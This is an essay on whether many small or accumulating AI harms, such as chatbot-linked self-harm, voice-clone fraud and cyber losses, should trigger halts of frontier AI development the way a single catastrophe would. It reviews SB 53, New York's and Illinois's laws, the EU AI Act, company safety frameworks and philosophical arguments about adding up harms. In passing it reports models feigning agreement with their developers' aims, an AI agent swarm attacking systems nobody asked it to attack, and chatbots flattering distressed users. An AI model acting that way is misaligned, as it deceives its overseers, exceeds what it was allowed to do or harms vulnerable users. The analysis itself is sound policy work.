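# Diffuse and cumulative AI harms versus discrete catastrophes as triggers for halting frontier AI development

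## What a halt trigger is, and how discrete, diffuse and cumulative harm differ

A halt trigger is a condition that a company, a government or a group of states sets in advance, on the understanding that a halt begins once it is met. During a halt, developers stop training or releasing more capable frontier AI models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition of frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. A frontier model may therefore become an ordinary one within a year. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, develop these models. They first pretrain a very large neural network on text and other data, using enormous amounts of computing power. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse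 some requests, test it, and release it as a chatbot or as a component for other firms' software. Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the risk could depend on a few go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a large training run and whether to release the result. A halt means deciding against one or both of these steps.

Much of the harm linked to AI so far is spread across many separate cases, whereas people who expect real-world harm to bring about a halt usually picture a single disaster with a date and a death toll. Some chatbot users have harmed or killed themselves after conversations that may have contributed. Criminals use cloned voices, faked video and generated text to defraud people and firms. Intruders who use AI to find or exploit software weaknesses impose losses on a great many firms, and most of these losses never make the news. No single case like these would stop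 an industry, but it remains an open question whether their combined harm could or should do so.

### Why make a halt conditional

PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* argues that the chance of AI soon causing a catastrophe is already large enough to justify a pause today, without waiting for a further condition to be met. It borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that when a deadline is uncertain, we should do what would be best if it were the earliest one possible.

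The conditional alternative lets development continue until a specified event occurs. A think-tank primer, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes the usual form, in which a developer whose model has capability X must delay release or development until protections Y are in place. In its worked example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release a model with this ability only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not release or even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

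The appeal of a halt trigger is partly political. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never can sign the same commitment, because the sceptic expects it to require little beyond some testing. Nobody has to give up anything they are doing today. Supporters also argue that a later halt leaves safety researchers with more capable models to study. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time.

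Koessler and colleagues think that setting a limit in advance helps prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes much the same case in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which warns that decisions could otherwise become ad hoc. The brief describes four types of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. A capability threshold, the most common type, is something the model can do. A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its size, as in American aviation, where a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For an outcome-based threshold, a developer lists intolerable outcomes and tests whether its model could uniquely enable someone to bring one about.

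All four are designed so that a model can cross them before anyone is harmed, whereas a trigger based on harm is met only after the damage has occurred and been counted.

Voluntary commitments of this kind can also be abandoned. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic's first safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said, in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors racing ahead. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, argues that companies should pause because AI models have already met, or nearly met, conditions that a cautious person might have set in 2020,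 such as feigning agreement with their developers' aims. This is weaker evidence that commitments fail, since the author wrote those conditions in hindsight and nobody broke a promise. Anthropic did drop an actual commitment, but it was one company's voluntary promise, and a rule that bound every developer might fare better. GovAI's proposal *Coordinated Pausing* addresses competition by having developers pause together. When one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work, and the other developers learn of it and pause related work too.

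A halt that starts on a condition also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period. When it ends, a new organisation founded at its start would specify the conditions under which development can safely continue.

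### From changing a feature to stopping training

A halt sits at the far end of a range of responses. In order of reach, a company can do the following, on its own initiative or because a government orders it:

1. Change a feature, for instance by blocking certain answers or handing a sensitive subject to a less capable model.
2. Restrict the product for some users, such as children or accounts with signs of misuse.
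3. Withdraw a model, or roll it back to an earlier version.
4. Pause the release of new, more capable models.
5. Stop training more capable models.

Only the last two are halts in the sense used here, because a company that withdraws a chatbot is still free to train a stronger one.

Most of these steps already appear in the companies' policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve policies and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. The Anthropic policy it quotes, which the company has since replaced, included most of the steps. If a model lacked the required protections, Anthropic might block responses or switch to a weaker model in one domain. If that did not reduce the risk enough, it would take the model down. It would also pause the training of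 any model at least as capable until its security was sufficient.

Some of these lack detail. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also builds models, lists reduced access, rollback and, as a last resort, full removal from the market, and it promises "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes NVIDIA for not specifying what would trigger a pause. The halting conditions that METR quotes depend on what a model can do, how it performs in tests and how well the company has protected it, not on how many people have been harmed.

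In November 2026 Anthropic took both of the last two steps, on a small scale. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. No security incident caused the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic said it had recently decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (roughly, how reliably a model does what its developers intend) than it had at the time, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. It is debatable whether six weeks at one company should be called a halt. The delay fits the definition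 for as long as it lasts, but it had no trigger, since Anthropic was not acting on a level of harm that it had named in advance. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and argues for slowing down instead.

The steps are listed by reach, not by how soon they would help a victim. Stopping training doesn't change the chatbots already in use, whereas changing a feature may protect someone by the next morning.

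### Four ways to describe a harm

A discrete catastrophe is severe harm from one bounded event with an identifiable start, place and cause. Diffuse harm is spread over many people or firms, with each case too small to cross a severity threshold. Cumulative harm grows over time as cases add up. Compounding harms interact, so their combined damage is greater than the sum of what each would do alone.

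To distinguish these, this section uses hᵢ for the harm in case i and T for the level at which a single case counts as severe.

- In a discrete catastrophe, one bounded event has hᵢ ≥ T.
- Harm is diffuse when there are many cases and every hᵢ < T.
- It is cumulative when the running total H(t), the sum of every hᵢ up to time t, keeps rising.
- Harms a and b compound when H(a and b together) > H(a) + H(b).

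Some current laws require a single case of harm above the threshold T. Under such a rule, diffuse harm never counts, however large the total harm H becomes across many separate cases. An aggregate trigger is a halt trigger based on H or on how fast H grows.

Any of the last three properties can turn up without the others. Suppose a chatbot gives a million people slightly wrong tax advice one afternoon and the company corrects it by evening. That harm is diffuse, but the total soon stops growing. Suppose instead that attackers shut down the same hospital every winter, badly each time. The total climbs year after year, yet nothing about it is spread thin. Two large events can compound with no diffuse harm in sight, as when an attack on the phone network coincides with a blackout and nobody can call an ambulance. Small harms can compound too. If voice-clone scams teach people to hang up on strangers,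 some of them will hang up on the bank's real fraud warning. (Some theorists think that harms which accumulate and interact like this could end in an existential catastrophe.)

Adding up harms is harder than the notation suggests, because the cases need a common scale. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for deciding which AI incidents call for an international response and tries them on ten incidents. Two of these were a flood of sexualised deepfake images and psychological harm from talking to chatbots. Both scored level 3 on a five-level severity scale in several categories of harm. Neither reached level 4, "severe", in any one category, and the scale had no way to add across categories. Elsewhere the paper rates the deepfakes 4 to 5 in aggregate, so the severity rating depends a good deal on how the harms are added.

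### Four test cases

| Case | One bounded event? | Each case small? | Total keeps growing? | Shared cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cyberattack blacks out a region | Yes | No | Not once power returns | Yes, the attack |
| A thousand unrelated voice-clone scams | No | Yes | Yes, while scams continue | Only the technique |
| One flaw exploited at ten thousand firms in a week | Arguably | For most firms | Until firms patch the flaw | Yes, the flaw |
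| One chatbot's behaviour across millions of conversations | No | Mostly | While the model stays in use | Yes, the model |

The blackout is the easy case, since Gomez and colleagues found that their rules worked reliably for incidents with a clear onset, high severity and an identifiable role for AI. But most households lose an evening of light and the food in their freezer, so much of the harm would also be diffuse if it were counted by household. The blackout is one large event because everybody agrees to count the blackout rather than the households it affects.

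A bounded event can also matter without being a catastrophe. One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. The attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but Amodei worried about the damage a more capable swarm could have done.

The thousand scams do not form an obvious larger event that could be counted. The criminals do not know each other, they use different tools, and their victims live in different places, so the scams share only a technique. The deepfake incident that Gomez and colleagues examined was closer to a single event. Thousands of uncoordinated people made the images, about 6,700 an hour at the peak, but they all used the image feature of one chatbot, Grok.

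How to classify the flaw at ten thousand firms depends on the rules for counting incidents. An EU regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires financial firms to aggregate related computer incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues adapted this idea in their rules, which group incidents that have a common technical, capability-related or contextual cause and fall within a set time window, then assess the group as one. Ten thousand modest break-ins then become a single very large incident with a start date and a known cause, similar to the blackout. The method works only if someone can see enough of the cases to know that they belong together. Shared causes must also be defined narrowly. If voice cloning in general counted as a shared capability, the thousand scams would be grouped into one incident too, and the test would no longer distinguish between kinds of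 harm.

The chatbot's harms have the clearest shared cause of all, since every conversation runs on the same model with the same trained habits, but they still don't amount to an event. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning continuing low-severity harm across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. They add that nobody can tell, in any one conversation, whether the harm would have happened without the AI. It is also hard to design a trigger for standing conditions. A trigger that requires only the presence of harm is always on, while one that requires more may never be set off by a serious kind of harm.

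Chatbot-linked self-harm resembles this last case, and AI-enabled fraud mostly resembles the thousand scams. Some cyber losses can be traced to one widely exploited flaw, and many others to unrelated break-ins. A shared cause makes it easier to treat many cases as one event, but someone may also be able to fix that cause. A software vendor can patch the flaw, and a developer can retrain or withdraw the chatbot, so the harms that are easiest to add up are often the ones for which a response short of a halt might be enough. Fraud committed by many culprits with many tools has no single remedy, and it is also the hardest of the three harms to trace to any particular frontier model.

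## How current rules count harm

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and all three define the harm they aim to prevent in almost the same words. The definition comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of a few listed things during the incident.

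Under this single-incident test, a developer or regulator does not add up harm across incidents. If 20,000 people each lose $60,000 in separate frauds, their combined loss of $1.2 billion is above the threshold, but the developer or regulator compares each $60,000 loss with the threshold separately. Likewise, sixty deaths after sixty separate conversations count as sixty incidents with one death each.

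The phrase "arising from a single incident" probably applies to the deaths as well as the property damage. Because no comma precedes the phrase, a lawyer could argue that it covers only the property damage. But the list of conduct is attached to the same phrase, so on that reading the deaths would need no connection to the listed conduct, which is hard to believe of a law this narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Illinois version, adds the comma and so applies the phrase to both kinds of harm.

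SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a court could treat one flaw exploited at ten thousand firms as one incident or as ten thousand. Under the law, courts should construe it liberally to serve its purposes, which favours counting one incident, but its drafting history favours counting them separately.

### What California took out

In July 2025, the bill could count harm from more than a single incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, gives the threshold as more than 100 people or $1 billion, from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The committee's amendments lowered the 100 to 50 and kept that phrase. By September 5, only "single incident" remained, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysis for a September 11 hearing.

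To show what the shorter wording removes, let g be a group of cases from one scheme or course of conduct, with hᵢ and T defined as before.

- SB 53 as enacted requires hᵢ > T for some single incident i.
- The July version would also have accepted a sum of hᵢ over one group g that exceeded T.
- An aggregate trigger would compare T with the total H, whether or not the cases were connected.

The July wording would therefore have covered a gang that used an AI agent to defraud strangers for a year, if the total losses were high enough. It would not have covered a thousand unrelated voice-clone scams, because "single" most naturally applies to "scheme" and "course of conduct" as well. A company's decision to keep offering a chatbot that harms its users could count as a course of conduct, but the July bill also required a "dangerous capability", and the four it listed did not include the ability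 to harm someone by talking to them.

That list became narrower too. In July it included models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and crimes that a model commits with limited human intervention. The enacted law covers only cyberattacks and crimes that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it mostly excludes cases where a criminal uses a model as a tool.

The September analysis lists thirteen ways the bill's sponsors had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. One is "narrowing and refining various definitions", but the list doesn't mention the missing phrase or explain its removal. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, had called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and overreaching. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) floor analysis, the group complained that developers would have to prepare for hypothetical risks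 instead of dealing with "actual, demonstrable harms". Organised fraud is one of the most demonstrable AI harms, yet the shorter wording leaves more of it out.

The legislature also changed its findings slightly, praising "adverse event reporting systems" in the July version and "incident reporting systems" in the enacted one. Medicines regulators collect adverse event reports partly because many cases that look unremarkable individually can together reveal a pattern. The edit may only have tidied the wording, but "incident" does fit the law California enacted.

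### Only listed conduct counts

Deleting the single-incident test would not be enough to bring most diffuse harm under SB 53, because the harm must also come from a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
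- evading the control of its developer or user.

Scams that people run with AI tools fail this test however much money the victims lose, because a human is directing them. If an AI agent runs frauds unsupervised, only the single-incident test can exclude them, because theft by false pretense is on the list. Such frauds may well become more common as agents improve.

Even a thousand chatbot-linked suicides would probably fall outside the definition, unless a court was willing to call what the chatbot did murder or assault. One could argue that there was no meaningful human oversight, since nobody supervises most conversations with a chatbot. But the chatbot's conduct would also have to amount to one of the listed crimes, and the legislature didn't list deliberately encouraging or aiding a suicide, which California treats as a separate crime.

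SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". A single death or bodily injury counts if it results from loss of control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The law does not define "loss of control", and the term may not cover a chatbot that gives a terrible answer to a customer using it as intended.

These definitions also affect what officials are likely to learn. A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services must give the date of the incident, which is easier to do for a blackout than for an ongoing harm. From January 2027, the office will publish aggregated information every year, but only about critical safety incidents, so the totals will omit harm that was too small or of the wrong kind to qualify. The law also protects certain employees who warn of a substantial danger to the public from a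 catastrophic risk. An employee who found that a chatbot was making many users slightly more likely to harm themselves could not rely on that protection, though California's general whistleblower law might help if the company was breaking another rule.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model" as the technology changes. The Legislature did not ask it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

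### Disclosure, not a halt

Even harm that passes every test in SB 53 sets off a report and not a halt. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these large developers, for failing to publish or report, for making false or misleading statements, or for departing from the framework. If a model killed 51 people and its developer had followed its framework and reported on time, the developer would not have broken these rules. (It would still face ordinary lawsuits.)

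SB 53 does not let the state stop a training run or a release. An early September version would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down after a critical incident, but the enacted law does not require this.

Current rules could lead to a halt indirectly, because a large developer must follow its own framework. If the framework promised a pause under certain conditions, that promise would have some legal force, and breaking it could cost the company up to $1 million. But the company can change the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Neither the penalty nor the publication requirement is much of an obstacle for a firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

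New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that amended it (New York State Senate, 2026) adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its single-incident requirement and list of conduct. Developers have 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Meeting this licence-like requirement takes paperwork and a fee, and the main penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

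New York's law gives the state slightly more scope to learn about diffuse harm. The office that administers the law may consider further reporting requirements, and its annual report, due from 2028, can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use these powers to publish figures on fraud or self-harm, but those figures would not count toward the law's threshold.

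Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers. Auditors may well find that a company is neglecting its own framework, but they have no particular reason to add up harms that the framework doesn't cover.

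### Earlier bills that could have counted more

California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The June 2024 version counted damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. That wording would easily have covered one attacker's campaign against many power companies.

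An even broader part of SB 1047, which attracted less attention, covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime could be any in the state's Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident. Encouraging a suicide is a crime that requires intent, so on a literal reading, enough deaths linked to one chatbot could have counted together. This argument might have failed in court, because a prosecutor would have had to explain what it means for a chatbot to intend something, and the bill set no number of deaths for "mass casualties". SB 53 rules the argument out before either question arises.

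SB 1047 also came closer to a halt trigger. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training a model covered by the bill, developers would have had to build a way to shut down the model and its training, and describe when they would use it. The June version would have let the attorney general ask a court to order a full shutdown or deletion of the model, but only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. The final bill referred more generally to injunctions. Such a court order would have stopped only the model in question. The bill also asked developers to take reasonable care that harms could be traced to a particular model, which anyone trying to add up diffuse harm would need.

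New York's first RAISE Act, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, without requiring a single incident. It covered CBRN weapons and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, and it prohibited deployment where the risk was unreasonable. Where a human inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, and the harm had to be foreseeable and preventable. New York later repealed this text and adopted California's definition. Legislators in both states had thus approved wording that might have allowed separate harms to be added together, but the surviving laws don't include it.

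### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold for reporting. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, and "indirectly" could cover a chatbot that contributed to a suicide.

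The reporting duty in Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, but not usually to providers of general chatbots. Providers usually have 15 days to report, ten after a death, and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which involves harm to the collective interests of people in several member states. The deadline for widespread infringements is a rare case in which the spread of a harm makes a duty stricter. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that helps these developers show they comply, treats serious harm to mental health as reportable. None of these rules sets a number of reports at which the authorities must act.

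The Act's other unit is systemic risk, which fits diffuse harm better than any other definition in force. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum death toll, does not require a single incident, and counts reach separately from negative effects.

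Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026.

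The reference to public health suggests that the Commission could use Article 93 against a chatbot that harms a few users in every million. The Code of Practice names public mental health among the risks that developers should consider, and it requires them to assess harmful manipulation in every case, alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities", meaning what the most advanced models can do. If an older and weaker chatbot flatters distressed users just as badly, the provider can argue that the harm has little to do with advanced capabilities. The argument is even stronger for voice cloning, which scammers can do with small, cheap models.

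The Commission would also have to show that a restriction was necessary when changing the chatbot's behaviour might be enough. Article 93 concerns the availability of a particular model, so even a recall would not halt training.

### What the companies call severe

Companies' own definitions of severe harm set a far higher threshold than the state laws do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, whether or not it comes from a single incident. But OpenAI gives a risk its closest attention under the framework only if, among other criteria, the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". That excludes most cumulative harm from chatbots, which builds up slowly and which the company could still correct. The 2025 framework also dropped persuasion, which an earlier version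 had tracked. OpenAI said it would handle this risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, used similar figures, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The policy counted such harm only if an AI model directly caused it and it would not have happened without the model. That condition is hard to meet for self-harm, where a chatbot is usually one influence among several. Anthropic handles conversations about suicide mainly through its usage policy and product safeguards.

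Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 comes closest to covering diffuse harm. It includes a capability level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm "at severe scale". Small effects on many people can add up to a large expected harm. But the framework doesn't give a number for "severe", and it measures a model's ability to manipulate people rather than how many users have been harmed.

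| Rule | Unit of counting | Threshold | Conduct covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | One incident | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | CBRN help, listed crimes without human oversight, evading control | Disclosure, reports, fines; audits in Illinois |
| SB 53 in July 2025 (superseded) | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Over 100 people, then over 50; or over $1 billion | As above, plus help with cyberattacks and crimes with limited human intervention | Disclosure, reports, fines |
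| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A series of cyberattacks; otherwise unspecified | Mass casualties or, except for CBRN weapons, $500 million | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, many crimes by models, comparable harms | Ban on release at unreasonable risk, shutdown capability, injunctions |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 (replaced) | Unspecified | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | CBRN weapons, many crimes by models | Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk, injunctions, fines |
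| EU AI Act, serious incident | One incident | One death, or another listed serious harm | Any incident or malfunction of a covered system | Report to the authorities |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Risk from a model, including its reach | Significant impact, with no number | Open, but specific to high-impact capabilities | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Unspecified, but instantaneous or irremediable | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release, and in some cases during development |
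| Anthropic, 2023 | Unspecified, but directly caused by a model | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Mainly dangerous misuse and autonomous action | Safeguards, with a pledge to pause that the company dropped in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Expected harm from a capability | "Severe", with no number | Includes CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Safeguards before release |

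## Whether many separate harms can justify what one catastrophe would

The single-incident test counts sixty deaths after sixty chatbot conversations separately, so their total can never trigger a halt. One objection is that sixty deaths are equally bad whether they happen all at once or one at a time. Another is that small harms can weaken a society until some part of it fails. A third is that repeated failures show developers can't control what they build. These arguments have different weaknesses, and each would support a different kind of trigger.

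### The argument from the sum

1. Fifty deaths caused by AI in a single hour would justify a halt.
2. Fifty such deaths spread over a year are just as bad.
3. Equally bad harms justify the same response.
4. Therefore, fifty deaths caused by AI over a year would justify a halt.

Fifty is roughly where California, New York and Illinois draw the line, but the argument has the same form for any number.

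Premise 2 looks obvious from the families' position, because each family loses someone either way. Dying together can even spare some grief. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. Schelling thought they should all board the same plane. Each of them is as likely to die as if they flew separately, but it is much less likely that some will survive to mourn the others.

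Safety regulators nonetheless treat deaths in one event as worse. *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), equates societal risk with large numbers of people "being killed in one go". HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years averages one per century. The same document's limit for the risk to an individual member of the public is 1 in 10,000 per year. If 10,000 neighbours each faced that risk independently, about one would die every year, a hundred times as many.

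The Dutch guideline for industrial sites, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains, is disproportionately strict about large accidents. The yearly probability of an accident that kills n or more people should stay below C/nᵅ. If α were 1, every death would have the same weight. The Dutch use α = 2 and C = 1/1,000, so the limit is one in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and one in 10 million for a hundred or more. In effect, one accident with a hundred deaths counts as much as 10,000 accidents with one death each.

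These rules give extra weight to deaths that happen together, but they don't justify giving scattered deaths no weight, as the single-incident test does. In a TU Delft example that resembles the case of a chatbot, a car has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would cause one death per century, while 10 million would cause a hundred a year, which the public may well find unacceptable even though no driver is in more danger than before.

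A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a national limit that would count those deaths:

E(N) + k·σ(N) ≤ β·100

E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year, σ(N) is the standard deviation, and k is 3. The factor β is higher for risks that people choose and lower for risks that others impose on them. For the car, E(N) is 100 and σ(N) is about 10, so E(N) + kσ(N) is about 130. That exceeds the limit of 100 that applies when β is 1, the committee's value for driving. If the same average of 100 deaths a year came from a disaster that killed 10,000 people once a century, the sum would be about 3,085. The disaster is far worse by this formula, but the scattered deaths also exceed the limit.

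HSE also accepts that low risks to individuals can add up to an unacceptable total. However, it judges this by how the public responds to "a particular event such as a railway disaster". It also notes that nobody has agreed on weights for adding different kinds of death, such as a child's and an elderly person's.

There is only poor evidence that the public wants large accidents to be given extra weight, which is one possible justification for doing so. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 sets of results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred the more catastrophic option, in which deaths were more likely to come together. Three found the opposite and three were mixed. One of the exceptions, *Equity and Public Risk*, found that a majority were averse to catastrophe. All these choices were hypothetical, and changing the wording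 could reverse them. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 78% of people chose a gamble over a certain outcome when the question mentioned deaths, but 72% chose the certain outcome when it mentioned lives saved.

People react strongly to hazards that strike many at once, and *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* offers an evolutionary explanation. But a legislator would need a better reason than dread to ignore deaths that happen separately.

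A stronger justification is that societies recover between small harms. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, 2013) simulated populations that lost the same number of people suddenly or gradually, and found that sudden losses affected population size more severely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, compares the certain loss of 200 people with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would give priority to preventing the larger disaster, because losing two-thirds of Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

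The difficulty of recovery is a good reason to treat 200 million deaths in one catastrophe differently from the same number spread across separate harms. It is a weak reason when fifty people die, since a large country would keep functioning whether they died in an hour or over a year. Recovery matters more for cyber losses. If attackers hit ten hospitals one at a time, the other nine can take each hospital's patients, which they can't do if all ten fail together.

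### Whether harms to different people add up

Some philosophers doubt that harms to separate people add up. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagines having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin, because nobody suffers five deaths. If he is right, the sum of many separate harms cannot justify a halt. The usual case for a halt after a catastrophe would fail too, because a catastrophe is also a set of separate deaths. Anyone who thinks a disaster that kills fifty people is worse than one that kills two rejects Taurek's view.

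T. M. Scanlon raises a narrower doubt in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a worker in the transmitter room of a television station, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon holds that we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

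Alex Voorhoeve, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), develops this into a rule called limited aggregation, which lets us add up weaker claims against a stronger one only if each weaker claim is serious enough to be relevant. Roughly, a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one if you may spare yourself the smaller harm instead of saving a stranger from the larger. You might be allowed to save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, but not to let the stranger die so you can finish watching a football match.

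Deaths are relevant to other deaths, so limited aggregation allows us to add them up. Financial losses are harder to weigh against deaths. SB 53 treats damage of over $1 billion as an alternative to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. If 20 million people each lost $50, limited aggregation would not let the $1 billion total outweigh even one death. If 20,000 people each lost $50,000, many of them may have lost a home or a pension, and those claims could well be relevant. The number of people fraud has ruined is therefore more informative here than the total they lost.

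Limited aggregation also weakens the objection that a halt might make hundreds of millions of people wait for a slightly better chatbot. Their position is much like that of the football audience. Patients who would survive if the next model sped up drug research have a stronger objection, because their lives are also at stake.

A small contribution to a large harm is different from a small harm. Derek Parfit makes this point in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, and Parfit argues that each of them acts wrongly.

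Another of the five mistakes is to ignore tiny chances of harm when many people face them. Suppose a design choice adds a one-in-ten-million chance that a conversation will contribute to a death. Nobody could detect this by reading transcripts, but over a billion conversations it would contribute to about a hundred deaths. The developer also has less excuse than any one torturer, because it made the choice for all billion conversations.

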